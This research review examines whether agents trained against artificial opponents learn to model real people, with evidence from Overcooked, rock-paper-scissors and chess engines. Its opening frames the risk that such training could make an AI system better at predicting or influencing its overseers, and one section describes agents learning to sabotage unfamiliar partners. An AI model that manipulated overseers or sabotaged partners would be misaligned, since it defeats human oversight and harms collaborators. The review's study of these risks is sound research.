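# Testing whether models trained against artificial opponents can model real people

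## What a test with unfamiliar human partners has to measure

Many AI systems learn to deal with others by practising with artificial opponents. A program learning to play poker, bargain over a price or cook beside a partner in a video game needs far more rounds of practice than it is practical to play with people, so its developers pair it with copies of itself, other models, scripted programs, or a model that plays a judge or a user. If the program later does well with people, it may have learned something about them, or it may have learned only about the machines it practised with, or only about the game.

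"Opponent" also covers partners in cooperative games. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2017) traces this usage to early research on competitive games such as chess.

For AI safety, the people who matter most are overseers, who grade, approve, monitor or correct an AI system's work. If a system became better at predicting or influencing overseers while it practised on machines, nobody would have set out to teach it that ability, and its developers might not think to look for it.

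The best-known form of such practice is self-play, in which a system plays with or against copies of itself. It worked very well in chess and Go. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) explains that it often goes wrong in cooperative games because the copies settle on private conventions that no outsider shares. This can happen even when all the partners are artificial. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026), four agents had to reach four different goals on a small grid. Agents trained by ordinary self-play scored 990 with copies of themselves and 77 with agents from other runs of the same training. A poor score with people may therefore reflect difficulty with any unfamiliar partner, rather than with people in particular.

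To test how a system copes with strangers, researchers can pair it with agents from another run of the same training, agents from a different training method, or a human proxy, which is a program fitted to human data to stand in for people. Dizdarević and colleagues built proxies for the cooperative card game Hanabi from more than 100,000 recorded two-player games and a smaller set of three-player games. They keep the proxies on a server so entrants to their challenge cannot tailor agents to them. Even a good proxy reproduces only the people in its data, who in this case are users of one website with a shared family of conventions. An off-the-shelf language model is a riskier stand-in because it may not play like a person. Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, found that leading models beat simple programs at rock,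 paper, scissors more often than people do. The most direct check is a held-out human test, which evaluates the system with real people whose behaviour played no part in its training.

### Three explanations of a better score

Suppose a system bargains with people before and after a period of self-play, and earns more afterwards.

A model trained against artificial opponents may earn more with unfamiliar human partners simply because it plays better. For example, it may have stopped making offers that the rules forbid or accepting deals that lose it money. Such improvements would raise its earnings with almost any partner.

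A model trained against artificial opponents may instead have become better at adapting to whichever partner it faces. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) describes agents that trained against programs with randomly drawn strategies. When they faced a fixed strategy, they identified it and switched to the best reply within a single episode. Such an agent would treat a person as another unfamiliar strategy. This kind of skill may transfer only partly to new opponents. In *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network to predict the next move of hand-written programs, or bots. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time. The network was right 69% of the time in games among the bots it had trained on and 56% in games among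 bots it had never seen, so some of what it had learned was evidently specific to the training bots.

The remaining possibility is knowledge of patterns that people share but other counterparts may not. People tend to open with rock, for instance, and Wang and colleagues cite evidence that they often repeat a move that has just won and change one that has just lost. A system that has learned these patterns has an advantage before its counterpart has done anything. However, a pattern in how people play may come from the design of the test. *Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game* (2014) reports a slight excess of rock among human players and suggests that this might be because rock was the left-most option on the screen.

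A system that learns a board game from random starting weights, with no human games to copy, can get its knowledge only from its training. A language model starts competitive training with an inherited human model, which is an ability to predict people that it gained in pretraining by learning to continue human text. That text also contains rulebooks and strategy guides, and pretraining leaves a model able to pick up patterns from its context. All three explanations therefore have an alternative, because the model may already have had the general skill, the adaptability or the knowledge of people, and competitive training may only have made it more inclined to use them. This is a practical concern, since *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) shows that pretrained language models can already predict people's choices in bargaining and persuasion games. A held-out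 human test of a language model needs at least the same model from before competitive training as a comparison.

### Prediction error, best response, regret and exploitation

An opponent model is whatever a system uses to predict a counterpart's behaviour. Albrecht and Stone give the standard form: a function that takes in some part of the history of play and predicts the player's next action, current goal or general type. Engineers may build this function as a separate module, or it may be implicit in a network's weights. Theory of mind is the richer ability to infer what others believe, want and intend, and to use those inferences to predict or influence what they do. A tally of past moves can be a good opponent model without any theory of mind.

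Let $u(a,b)$ be the system's payoff when it plays $a$ and the counterpart plays $b$. Let $p(b)$ be the probability that the counterpart plays $b$, and $q_t(b)$ the system's forecast of that probability in round $t$. If the counterpart actually plays $b_t$, the prediction error over $T$ rounds is

$$E=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}D(q_t,b_t)$$

where $D$ is some measure of distance. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, count the percentage of wrong guesses. Dizdarević and colleagues use cross-entropy, $-\log q_t(b_t)$, which grows as the forecast gives less probability to the move that came.

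A best response is an action with the highest expected payoff against the counterpart's actual habits:

$$BR(p)=\arg\max_a\sum_b p(b)\,u(a,b)$$

Regret is what the system loses by doing anything else. With $r_t$ for the payoff it received in round $t$ and $r_t^{*}$ for the payoff under the best possible response,

$$R_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}(r_t^{*}-r_t)$$

Outside simple games, the best possible response may be unknown, especially when the partner is a person who is also adapting. Riemer and colleagues note that researchers usually use total reward as the measure instead.

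Exploitation needs a safe strategy to measure from. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, a Nash equilibrium supplies one: it is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by departing alone, and a player who sticks to it can expect at least a guaranteed amount against anybody. If $\sigma$ is the strategy that the system plays and $\sigma^{eq}$ the equilibrium strategy, exploitation is the difference in expected payoff against the same counterpart:

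$$X=u(\sigma,p)-u(\sigma^{eq},p)$$

Caen, Winands and Soemers (2026), in *StratFormer*, measure this in a small form of poker. They deal identical cards to their system and to an equilibrium player so that luck in the deal cancels out. Their similar-sounding term "exploitability" measures the reverse, how much an ideal opponent could take from a given strategy beyond the equilibrium value.

### A player who favours rock

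Take rock, paper, scissors with 1 point for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss. The only equilibrium is to play each move a third of the time, at random. Now let the counterpart choose rock 50% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 20%, independently in each round. The three possible replies have these expected payoffs:

- Rock beats scissors and loses to paper: 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1
- Paper beats rock and loses to scissors: 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3
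- Scissors beats paper and loses to rock: 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2

The best response is to play paper every time, for 0.3 a round. The equilibrium strategy averages the three payoffs and earns exactly 0.

The equilibrium player could have a flawless opponent model, writing down the correct forecast of 50/30/20 before each round, and still play at random. Its exploitation would be 0 and its regret would grow by 0.3 a round. Riemer and colleagues found something close to this in language models when they set several of them against a program that never changed its move.

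Even a perfect forecast has a prediction error above zero when a person's moves are partly random. If a player chooses rock half the time, someone who always bets on rock is right half the time. Forecasting with the player's true probabilities gives an average cross-entropy of 1.03 (in natural logarithms), compared with 1.10 for assigning a third to each move. We therefore can't judge a model of a person from its raw error without knowing how predictable that person was.

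Conversely, a player can earn the full 0.3 without forecasting anything. A one-line script that always plays paper does this. A learner that keeps repeating whichever move has earned the most eventually does too, though it stores no information about the other player as such. Changing the opponent exposes the script. Against someone who plays rock 20%, paper 30% and scissors 50% of the time, it loses 0.3 a round, while a player who tracked the change would switch to rock and earn 0.2.

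Better general play can raise a score here too. A system that starts out playing only scissors loses 0.2 a round to the opponent that favors rock. Suppose it then practices against copies of itself, which exploit any predictable habit, and ends up near the equilibrium. Its score against the same opponent rises from −0.2 to 0, although it has learned nothing about that opponent. One of the learning programs that Lanctot and colleagues trained against another of the same kind ended up in roughly this position. It was hard to beat, but it averaged roughly −0.5 points per 1,000 rounds against a population of 43 bots, while the best of those bots averaged 288 against the same population.

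Caution also reduces how much a player exploits an opponent. The player who always picks paper loses a full point a round to anyone who notices and switches to scissors. Playing equilibrium half the time and paper the other half earns 0.15 points a round on average against the opponent who favors rock, and loses 0.5 at worst. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) discusses methods that exploit an opponent while guaranteeing at least the value of the game in expectation. The winnings of a system that uses one of these methods may understate how well it models its opponent.

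Sessions with people tend to be short, so luck can also affect which player scores higher. Over ten rounds, the constant paper player expects 3 points, with a standard deviation of about 2.5, and the equilibrium player expects 0, with a standard deviation of about 2.6. The equilibrium player will therefore often finish ahead. Over 100 rounds, the expected gap is 30 points and each standard deviation is about 8, so the difference is clear, provided the person's habits have not changed.

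### From history to payoff

Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, arrange these quantities in a chain:

history → forecast → best response → action → payoff

In the example, the history is a record of past rounds, the forecast is 50/30/20, the best response is paper, the action is whatever the system plays, and the payoff depends on what the counterpart plays at the same time. The chain is a way of sorting evidence. As the constant paper player shows, a system can win without making a forecast or working out a best response, and Xie and colleagues do not claim that language models compute these steps internally.

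Each kind of test opens a different part of the chain to view.

| Test | What researchers observe | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Live play with people or programs | Actions and payoff | Whether any forecast lay behind the actions |
| Forecasting recorded choices | The forecast from a fixed history | Whether the system would act on it |
| Questions about a character's beliefs in a story | An answer about someone's state of mind | Both the forecast and the action in a real encounter |
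| Play after researchers supply a correct forecast or belief | The step from information to action | Whether the system could have inferred the information itself |
| Play with a stated forecast before each move | Forecast and action side by side | Whether the forecast caused the action |

The belief questions in the third row come from developmental psychology, and they raise a problem of construct validity, which is whether a test measures the ability it is named after. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic Large Language Models* that the classic stories and their answers are all over the internet, so a model may have seen them in training.

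Good results on one measure do not guarantee good results on another. Dizdarević and colleagues score the forecasting of human moves separately from cooperation with their human proxies, because human-compatible play does not ensure accurate prediction. The two results can also differ because of how researchers collect the data. In live play, each action changes what the system sees next. A bargainer who opens with an insulting offer will face an angrier partner than one who opens politely, and will have a different history to forecast from. If researchers use recorded histories instead, every system forecasts from the same evidence, but none can try a move to see how the person reacts.

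## Cooperative agents trained with copies of themselves meet people in Overcooked

Overcooked is a video game in which cooks share an awkward kitchen and serve as many dishes as they can before time runs out. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built a simplified two-player version to test how well agents trained only with other agents would work with people. Researchers have reused these kitchens many times, so the weaknesses of this first design also affect much of the later evidence.

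### Why cooperation is the harder test

By 2019, agents that had trained against other agents were doing very well against human experts at games such as Go and Dota, even though the experts were unfamiliar opponents. Carroll and colleagues suspected that this was because the games were competitive. They explain the idea with two small game trees, in which first the agent and then the human chooses left or right.

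In one tree, the game is zero-sum, so the agent plans for the reply that would hurt it most. It goes right, which guarantees it at least 3, and gets 7 if the human picks the wrong reply. In the other tree, both players receive the same payoff, so the agent plans for a partner who will help it reach the best outcome, and goes left for a payoff of 8. If the human picks the wrong reply, both get 1, the worst outcome in the tree.

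Let $u(a,b)$ again be the agent's payoff. In the zero-sum tree, the agent's plan comes with a floor:

$$a^*=\arg\max_a\min_b u(a,b),\qquad u(a^*,b)\ge 3\ \text{ for every reply } b$$

In the shared-payoff tree, it comes with a ceiling:

$$a^*=\arg\max_a\max_b u(a,b),\qquad u(a^*,b)\le 8\ \text{ for every reply } b$$

So if the other player responds in a way the agent did not plan for, the agent still gets at least its planned payoff in the zero-sum game, but at most its planned payoff in the game with a shared payoff.

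The floor protects only an agent that has found the safe strategy, and an agent with a wrong model can still miss winnings. The equilibrium player in the rock, paper, scissors example missed 0.3 points a round this way, though it did not lose. An agent can beat people at a two-player zero-sum game with a bad opponent model or with none, so winning against people is weak evidence of modelling them. Good results from mixed teams can also mislead. Teams of people and agents had done well in Dota and Capture the Flag, but Carroll and colleagues point out that the agents' individual skill may explain those results. The floor also disappears in games with several rivals, such as Diplomacy, where researchers have kept agents close to human play during training.

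### The kitchens, the human models and the agents

In the simplified game, players put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, tip the soup into a dish and carry it to a serving counter. Each soup earns both players 20 points. On every step a player can move in one of four directions, stand still, or interact with whatever is in front of them. Both players can see the whole kitchen. There are five kitchens, or layouts:

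- **Cramped Room** is so small that the players easily collide.
- **Asymmetric Advantages** gives each player a better position for some jobs than for others.
- **Coordination Ring** makes the players travel around a loop without blocking each other.
- **Forced Coordination** divides the kitchen so that neither player can serve a soup alone.
- **Counter Circuit** rewards players who pass onions over a counter instead of carrying them around it.

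Carroll and colleagues recorded pairs of people playing each layout. After discarding incomplete and very poor games, they had roughly 16 per layout (the range was 12 to 17), each about 1,200 steps long. They split these games at random into two sets. They trained a network on one set by behaviour cloning, which is supervised learning of the move a person made in each situation. This network was the human model that agents could use in training. They trained a second network the same way on the other set and kept it for testing, as the human proxy. Without this split, an agent could have scored well just by learning the quirks of the network it was later tested with.

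Neither network imitated people very well. The cloned players sometimes got stuck, for example by walking into each other forever, so the researchers added a rule that made a stuck player move at random. On Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, cloned players paired with themselves did much worse than an average person.

The main comparison was between four kinds of agent. The self-play agent practised with itself. Population-based training had three agents practise with one another and periodically replaced the worst with an altered copy of the best. The human-aware agent learned by reinforcement learning with the training human model as its partner, usually after some self-play. The imitation agent was that same human model playing the game.

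The researchers also trained a "gold standard" agent directly with the test proxy. Its score is a rough estimate of how well a learning agent could do with this partner. The score was lower than self-play agents' scores with their own copies because the proxy plays less skillfully. Comparing a self-play agent with the gold standard therefore avoids attributing the partner's limitations to the agent.

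### Scores with the proxy and with people

The self-play and population-trained agents did extremely well when paired with agents like themselves, but struggled even to match the imitation agent when paired with the proxy. The human-aware agent did much better with the proxy and came closer to the gold standard.

Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each person played all five layouts with the same agent, either the self-play, the population-trained or the human-aware one. The human-aware agent outscored both others in three layouts and roughly matched the better of them in the other two. An analysis of variance found an overall effect of agent type (F(2,224) = 6.49, p < .01). Follow-up tests, corrected for multiple comparisons, showed that the human-aware agent scored higher than the self-play agent (p = .01) and the population-trained agent (p < .01).

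These figures exclude 41 games, spread fairly evenly over the three agents, in which people were not really trying to cook. They mostly watched the agent or got in its way, perhaps because they knew it was an AI and wanted to see where it would fail. When these games are included, the p-value for the advantage over self-play rises to .06. It isn't obvious that they should be excluded, since real people do test an agent's limits, and overseers do so as part of their job.

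The effect was weaker with people than with the proxy, and Carroll and colleagues suggest this is because people learned to work around the agents. In Cramped Room, the self-play agent kept taking one route to the serving counter even when a person stood in the way, and people worked this out and moved. The proxy can't learn during a game, so it kept colliding with the agent. Human flexibility helped the rigid agents most, because the human-aware agent needed less accommodation. The human-aware agent also had a smaller advantage with people because its training partner resembled the proxy more closely than it resembled a live person. The comparison is also slightly inexact, because the researchers improved the training settings after the user study and reran only the simulations.

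A team's score in a held-out human test can therefore rise because the person has learned to predict the agent. This seriously complicates using the score to measure how well the agent predicts the person.

Carroll and colleagues tried to measure prediction separately. In games between people and agents, they checked how much probability each agent's own policy gave to the person's actual moves. Self-play and population-trained policies predicted these moves poorly, while the two cloned networks did decently. The researchers conclude that a self-play agent in effect expects its partner to behave like itself. This is a reasonable interpretation, but the measurement only shows that people don't play like self-play agents. A network that outputs its own next move may not forecast anyone else's. The human-aware agent is credited here with the forecasts of the network it trained beside, so this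 doesn't show that the agent learned to make them itself.

### Better partners without human data

If self-play falls short because the agent meets only one kind of partner, an obvious remedy is to train it with more kinds. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) did this in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, using a method they call fictitious co-play. They trained 32 self-play agents from different random starting points so that the agents would settle on different conventions. They saved three copies of each agent: an unskilled one from the start of training, one from the point where it reached half its final reward, and one from the end. They then trained a new agent to do as well as possible with all 96 of these frozen partners.

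In an online study, 114 participants each played 20 one-minute games with various agents. Teams with the fictitious co-play agent delivered more soups than teams with any other agent, including one trained with a cloned human (p < .001 for every comparison). People also preferred it as a partner. The agent trained with a cloned human still beat the ordinary self-play agent, as it had in 2019. Strouse and colleagues fitted their cloned humans to only five recorded games per layout, so an agent trained with a better human model might have scored higher, although they report cloning results broadly comparable to the earlier ones.

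The unskilled partners were essential. With a human proxy, the agent averaged 10.6 deliveries, while a version trained only with the finished partners averaged 4.7. Removing the earlier checkpoints also significantly lowered scores with people. The unskilled partners may have helped because participants spent much of each game standing still, which half-trained self-play agents often do and fully trained ones rarely do.

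This result changes how we should read the 2019 experiment. The fictitious co-play agent never trained on human play, so it had little opportunity to learn anything specific to people. Human data did have some influence, because Strouse and colleagues used a model that imitated human play as one of the test partners when choosing agents for the study. But the agent trained only with varied and often incompetent machines, and it still outperformed one that had practised with an imitation of a person. This favours a general ability to cope with strangers as the explanation for a better score with people.

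However, every partner in that pool was trying, well or badly, to maximise the official score, and people sometimes want something else. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2023) describes a kitchen where onion soup is the efficient choice because the tomatoes are far away. All the partners produced by fictitious co-play cooked onions. When a human player started a tomato soup, the agent trained with those partners added onions and made it worthless.

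Their remedy, hidden-utility self-play, gives a training partner a private reward function

$$R_w(s,a_1,a_2)=\phi(s,a_1,a_2)^{T}w$$

where $\phi$ records events such as picking up a tomato or delivering a soup, and $w$ is a list of randomly drawn weights. A partner with a large weight on tomatoes will fetch tomatoes whether or not this is efficient. The researchers trained many such partners, removed near-duplicates, and mixed the rest with ordinary score-maximising ones. The final agent still aimed for the official score but had to get it alongside partners with other priorities.

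With a scripted partner that put only tomatoes in the pot, the new agent scored 278, while the older methods scored between 16 and 23. Yu and colleagues then tested the agents with 60 volunteers, divided among five layouts. In the distant-tomato kitchen, the new agent correctly added a tomato to a part-filled pot an average of 1.41 times per game, and the other agents never did. In a kitchen with several kinds of order, it scored 383 with people, while the others scored at most 324. In the two simplest onion-only kitchens, the methods performed about equally well.

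This training also used no human data, but it relied on some human knowledge because the researchers chose which events a partner might care about. They included events involving tomatoes, which prepared the agent for partners who like tomatoes. The training would not have prepared it in this way for a preference the researchers had not listed.

In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023) varied their agents' conventions instead of their preferences. They trained a series of self-play partners and rewarded each new one for scoring badly with the earlier ones. Without safeguards, this reward teaches agents to sabotage unfamiliar partners. An agent can put a plate somewhere odd, see whether its partner responds as its own copy would, and stop cooperating if it doesn't. To prevent this, the researchers started some training games with a random mixture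 of moves by familiar and unfamiliar partners, then switched without notice to ordinary self-play, where an agent's earlier sabotage might lower its own score.

In a test with 25 users in Coordination Ring, an agent that had learned from the whole set of conventions averaged 3.68, compared with 2.08 for self-play and 3.25 for users paired with an expert human. The lead over the expert human was only just statistically significant (p = .045).

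Sarkar and colleagues also checked which conventions their users had followed. In 20 of 25 cases, the closest match was the first convention in the series, the one plain self-play had found, yet plain self-play had the worst score. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that self-play agents fail mainly because they settle on habits alien to people. It seems that the self-play agent often had roughly the right convention but could not cope when users strayed from it, as they all did at some point. The evidence is indirect, because fewer than half of the recorded situations clearly matched any one convention, and all the situations came from games in which the improved agent was influencing play.

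The more recent methods search for difficult partners automatically. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) introduced a generative model that can produce new partners by blending the strategies of existing ones. Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, added an adversary that picks whichever partner the learning agent currently handles worst. For a partner $P$ and a learning agent $C$, the adversary maximises

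$$J(P,P)-J(P,C)$$

where $J$ is a team's expected score. The researchers call this regret, although $J(P,P)$ is what the partner achieves with its own copy and not necessarily the best that any teammate could do. A partner that simply refuses to work scores nothing with its copy either, so the adversary gains nothing by choosing it. The generative model stays frozen throughout, which prevents the adversary from teaching it to sabotage.

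Forty people each played six rounds with different agents. In a kitchen that allowed both onion and tomato soup, the new method scored 38% higher than the previous best. In Counter Circuit, its score did not differ significantly from those of the two strongest older methods, possibly because all three were near the maximum. Three of the reported p-values are below $10^{-40}$, and one of those is below $10^{-100}$. Values this small are hard to get from 40 people if each person counts as one observation, so the statistics probably understate the uncertainty.

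### What a human proxy leaves out

Chaudhary and colleagues' method had clearly outperformed all its simulated-population rivals in both kitchens when the partner was a cloned human. With real people, it lost its lead over two of them in Counter Circuit. Tests with a proxy can thus show a difference between agents that is absent or smaller with real partners.

Testing with proxies can also hide a method's advantage. Yu and colleagues found almost no advantage for their method when they tested it with the 2019 proxies. They blame the proxies, whose games covered only a narrow part of what human players did. A network that imitates the average of several styles may not reproduce any of them well. The 2019 proxies were also trained on games in kitchens that had only onions, so they couldn't be used to test cooperation in kitchens with tomatoes.

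*Optimal Behavior Prior* (2022) uses a simulated "ground truth" human so that users' adaptation to the agent will not confound the comparison. This is sensible for isolating one ingredient of a training method. But Carroll and colleagues give this adaptation as one of the main reasons for their weaker results with people, so a simulated human that doesn't adapt can't show how large the benefit will be in practice. Yu and colleagues were concerned that people told to score as high as possible in live tests may just adapt to the agent. They therefore added a free-play stage and treated participants' rankings of the agents as the more basic measure.

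### Unfamiliar states or a misread partner

An agent may fail with a new partner because it misjudges what the partner will do. It may also fail because the partner creates a situation that never came up in training, such as a plate left on an unusual counter, and the agent has no sensible response. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, argue that unfamiliar situations cause most of these failures in the original kitchens.

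They illustrate the distinction with a toy game. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons to light a bulb, and Bob has to guess the animal from the bulb. There are twice as many bulbs as buttons, and the bulb's number is always odd for one animal and even for the other, so Bob doesn't need to know which button Alice prefers. But a Bob trained by self-play sees only the bulbs that his own Alice lights, and fails with an Alice who prefers another button. A Bob trained with an Alice who presses buttons at random always guesses correctly, whichever button Alice prefers.

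To test the idea in Overcooked, Gessler and colleagues trained ten self-play agents, paired them with one another, and saved every tenth situation from the resulting games. Each agent then resumed training with its own copy, starting from these saved situations. The agents never trained together, so they could not form shared conventions. The table shows their average scores after ordinary training and after training from the saved situations.

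| Layout | Ordinary: own copy | Ordinary: stranger | Saved situations: own copy | Saved situations: stranger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Scores with strangers more than doubled in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, although no agent had practised with a stranger. The paper's claim that the gap is nearly closed fits Forced Coordination much better than Coordination Ring, where 71 of the original 118 points remain. The experiment shows that unfamiliar situations can cause this kind of failure. Because all the strangers were artificial, it doesn't show how much of the failure with people came from unfamiliar situations.

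Carroll and colleagues had considered the same objection in 2019. A cloned human behaves more erratically than a self-play partner, so training with one would expose an agent to more situations whether or not the clone resembled a person. They gave two reasons to doubt that this fully explained their results. One was that population-based training should also make agents more robust, but it hadn't helped. This is not very persuasive, because their population had only three members, which trained together and could easily have ended up playing alike.

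Their other reason is stronger. They had also tested a planning program, which works out each move afresh from its current situation, so no situation is unfamiliar to it. It too did far worse with the proxy than with a copy of itself, largely because it planned for a partner who moved at optimal speed. Its score improved when the researchers gave it the proxy's exact policy, so the wrong model of its partner had been hurting its play. But they could run this test in only two layouts, and only with a proxy simplified to have no randomness.

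For the learning agents, the 2019 study supports a narrower inference than the original one. It shows that self-play prepared agents poorly for people and that practice with a cloned human prepared them better, but not that the clone's resemblance to people was what helped. Even the gold standard is ambiguous, because an agent that trains with the test proxy becomes familiar with the situations the proxy creates as well as with its habits. A cleaner comparison would use a training partner as erratic as the clone but unlike a person. Fictitious co-play roughly does this, and its agents outperformed those trained with a clone.

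The tomato result is open to a similar reading. An agent that adds a tomato to a pot of tomatoes may have inferred what its partner wants, or it may just have learned to add tomatoes to pots that already contain them. Because both players see the whole kitchen, a partner's intention is often visible in the state of the game.

Gessler and colleagues designed new kitchens to remove this shortcut. Players see only what is near them, and in some layouts only one player can see which recipe to cook. Wider experience helps much less in these kitchens. In one, agents averaged 154 with their own copies and −55 with unfamiliar partners, and training from saved situations raised the score with unfamiliar partners only to −17. In another, called Demo Cook, the uninformed player must work out the recipe by watching which ingredient the other puts in the pot. These tests again used only artificial partners.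 With people in the informed role, Demo Cook would be a better test of whether an agent can interpret a human partner's actions, because the agent has no other way to learn the recipe.

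## Self-play agents and human moves in chess and Diplomacy

An agent has to predict what its partner will do to succeed in Demo Cook. It can play chess well without predicting its opponent, because in a two-player zero-sum game a sound strategy guarantees a minimum result whatever mistakes the opponent makes. Chess also has an enormous record of human decisions, so researchers can take a position from a real game, have a program choose a move, and check whether the person made the same one.

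### How often engines choose the move that a person chose

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, ran this check on three kinds of chess program. Stockfish, then the computer chess champion, searched through possible continuations and scored the resulting positions by rules that human experts had written. Leela Chess Zero (Leela), an open-source version of AlphaZero, learned from games against itself. The researchers built the third program, Maia, with the same kind of neural network as Leela, but trained it to predict the next move in games between people.

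The games came from Lichess, a free chess website where the average rating was 1525. The researchers made nine test sets, one for each 100-point rating band from the 1100s to the 1900s. Each set held 10,000 games between two players from the same band. They left out very fast games, moves made with under 30 seconds on the clock, and the first ten half-moves of each game, which players often know by heart. That left roughly 500,000 positions per band. They also trained nine versions of Maia, each on 12 million games from a single band.

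The table gives the highest accuracy some of the versions reached and the band in which they reached it. The numbers for Leela's versions are internal ratings and aren't comparable with Lichess ratings.

| Program and version | Highest share of human moves matched | Band |
|---|---|---|
| Maia, trained on the 1100s | 50.8% | 1200s |
| Maia, trained on the 1500s | 52.2% | 1700s |
| Maia, trained on the 1900s | 52.9% | 1900s |
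| Leela 1000 | 26.3% | 1100s |
| Leela 2700 | 40.2% | 1400s |
| Leela 3200 | 46.0% | 1900s |
| Stockfish, search depth 1 | 39.1% | 1900s |
| Stockfish, search depth 5 | 35.4% | 1900s |
| Stockfish, search depth 15 | 41.1% | 1900s |

Stockfish matched human moves less often at depth 5 than at depth 1, although deeper search makes it stronger. Its accuracy in predicting them was almost the same at depths 11, 13 and 15, although its strength differed.

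Leela predicted human moves more accurately as self-play made it stronger, so a program's moves can become more like people's without any human data. This must be partly because people are trying to win too. All the programs were more accurate when one move was much better than the rest, as when a player can recapture a piece. But finding good moves predicts people only crudely. Leela 2700 matched about 40% of the moves of players rated 1100, 1500 and 1900 alike, although these players choose different moves. By contrast, each version of Maia was most accurate for players rated near the band it had trained on.

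Making an engine stronger can either raise or lower its accuracy at predicting people's moves. It agrees with people more often when it stops making beginners' mistakes, but less often when it starts finding tactics that most people overlook. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that letting Maia search ahead before choosing a move reduced its accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points, although search is crucial to the playing strength of programs like Leela. Maia was also better than Leela at matching people's blunders, which training to win removes.

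This test treats an engine's own move as its prediction of what a person would play, as Carroll and colleagues' check did with their self-play agents. It therefore doesn't rule out that Leela's network contains information that could help predict human moves, though the network trained through self-play, without human games.

*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced Maia-3, which matched 57.1% of human moves in 884,049 positions from Lichess games. On the same positions, the original Maia matched 51.6% and Allie, the previous best predictor, matched 55.9%. Maia-3 receives both players' ratings, the current position and the seven before it. The earlier positions have almost no bearing on which move is best, but including them improved the predictions substantially, perhaps because people follow plans. Players with the same rating don't all choose the same move, so 57%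 may be closer to the highest achievable score than it sounds.

Monroe and colleagues also used their network design to make Leela stronger, and they conclude that human compatibility and performance need not be opposing goals. But they trained the networks separately, using human games for prediction and Leela's self-play games for strength, so the success of the design at both tasks doesn't show that training a network to win also teaches it to predict people.

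Even very simple programs can sometimes identify a player's skill group. *Predicting Human Chess Moves* (2025) describes models based on short sequences of moves typical of each group. Given a game's first 16 half-moves, a selector chose the right group up to 31.7% of the time.

### Leela with a piece missing

In odds chess, the stronger side starts without a piece. An engine that gives up a knight or a rook would almost certainly lose to perfect play, so it can score only if its opponent makes mistakes. Unlike an ordinary chess result, a good result at odds is therefore a sign that the engine exploits its opponent's weaknesses.

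Leela's early results when playing without a knight were poor. In March 2024 it won two games against the grandmaster David Navara, drew two and lost six. In December a newer version played Awonder Liang, who had almost the same rating as Navara, and won six, drew seven and lost one, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025). Kaufman reports in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* that Hikaru Nakamura scored 12.5% in 16 blitz games at knight odds, and that other players in the world's top 50 had scored only 4% in 80 games. Playing without a rook, Leela won 39 blitz games, drew 11 and lost 9 against top-50 grandmasters, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025). The engine's developers and supporters reported these informal matches themselves, but the improvement is too large to attribute to luck.

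Several changes lay behind it, and they involve quite different assumptions about the opponent. The earliest was a setting called contempt, described in Leela Chess Zero's *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* (2023). Leela's network estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss, and contempt adjusts these estimates for an assumed gap in rating. For knight odds, the developers suggested a gap of 250 points. Contempt doesn't change the network's move probabilities, so the only information it adds about the opponent is a level of skill. Sadler, in *Setting up WDL Contempt for Leela in Nibbler*, compares it to telling Leela that the opponent is rated 400 points lower and asking for openings with the best winning chances.

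A later change concerned Leela's search, which plays out many continuations and returns more often to the promising ones. The longer Leela searches, the more it concentrates on the opponent's best replies, which can be a handicap when it gives odds. *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) measured this effect at queen odds against a fixed opponent. Leela won 35% of games when it searched 800 positions per move and 25% when it searched 20,000.

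Joshi's remedy was to stop the simulated opponent from improving. Suppose the search reaches a position $s$ in which the opponent is to move. For the first $L$ visits it proceeds as usual and counts how often it tries each reply $a$. It then freezes these counts, $n_L(s,a)$, and draws all later replies at random with probability

$$P(a\mid s)=\frac{n_L(s,a)}{L}$$

The simulated opponent is Leela itself after a short search, so it keeps making hasty mistakes while Leela's own moves improve with further search. With this change, the win rate rose to 58% at 800 positions and 82% at 20,000. Joshi reports a gain of about 150 rating points against people online. The method uses no human games, so this gain came from assuming a weaker opponent.

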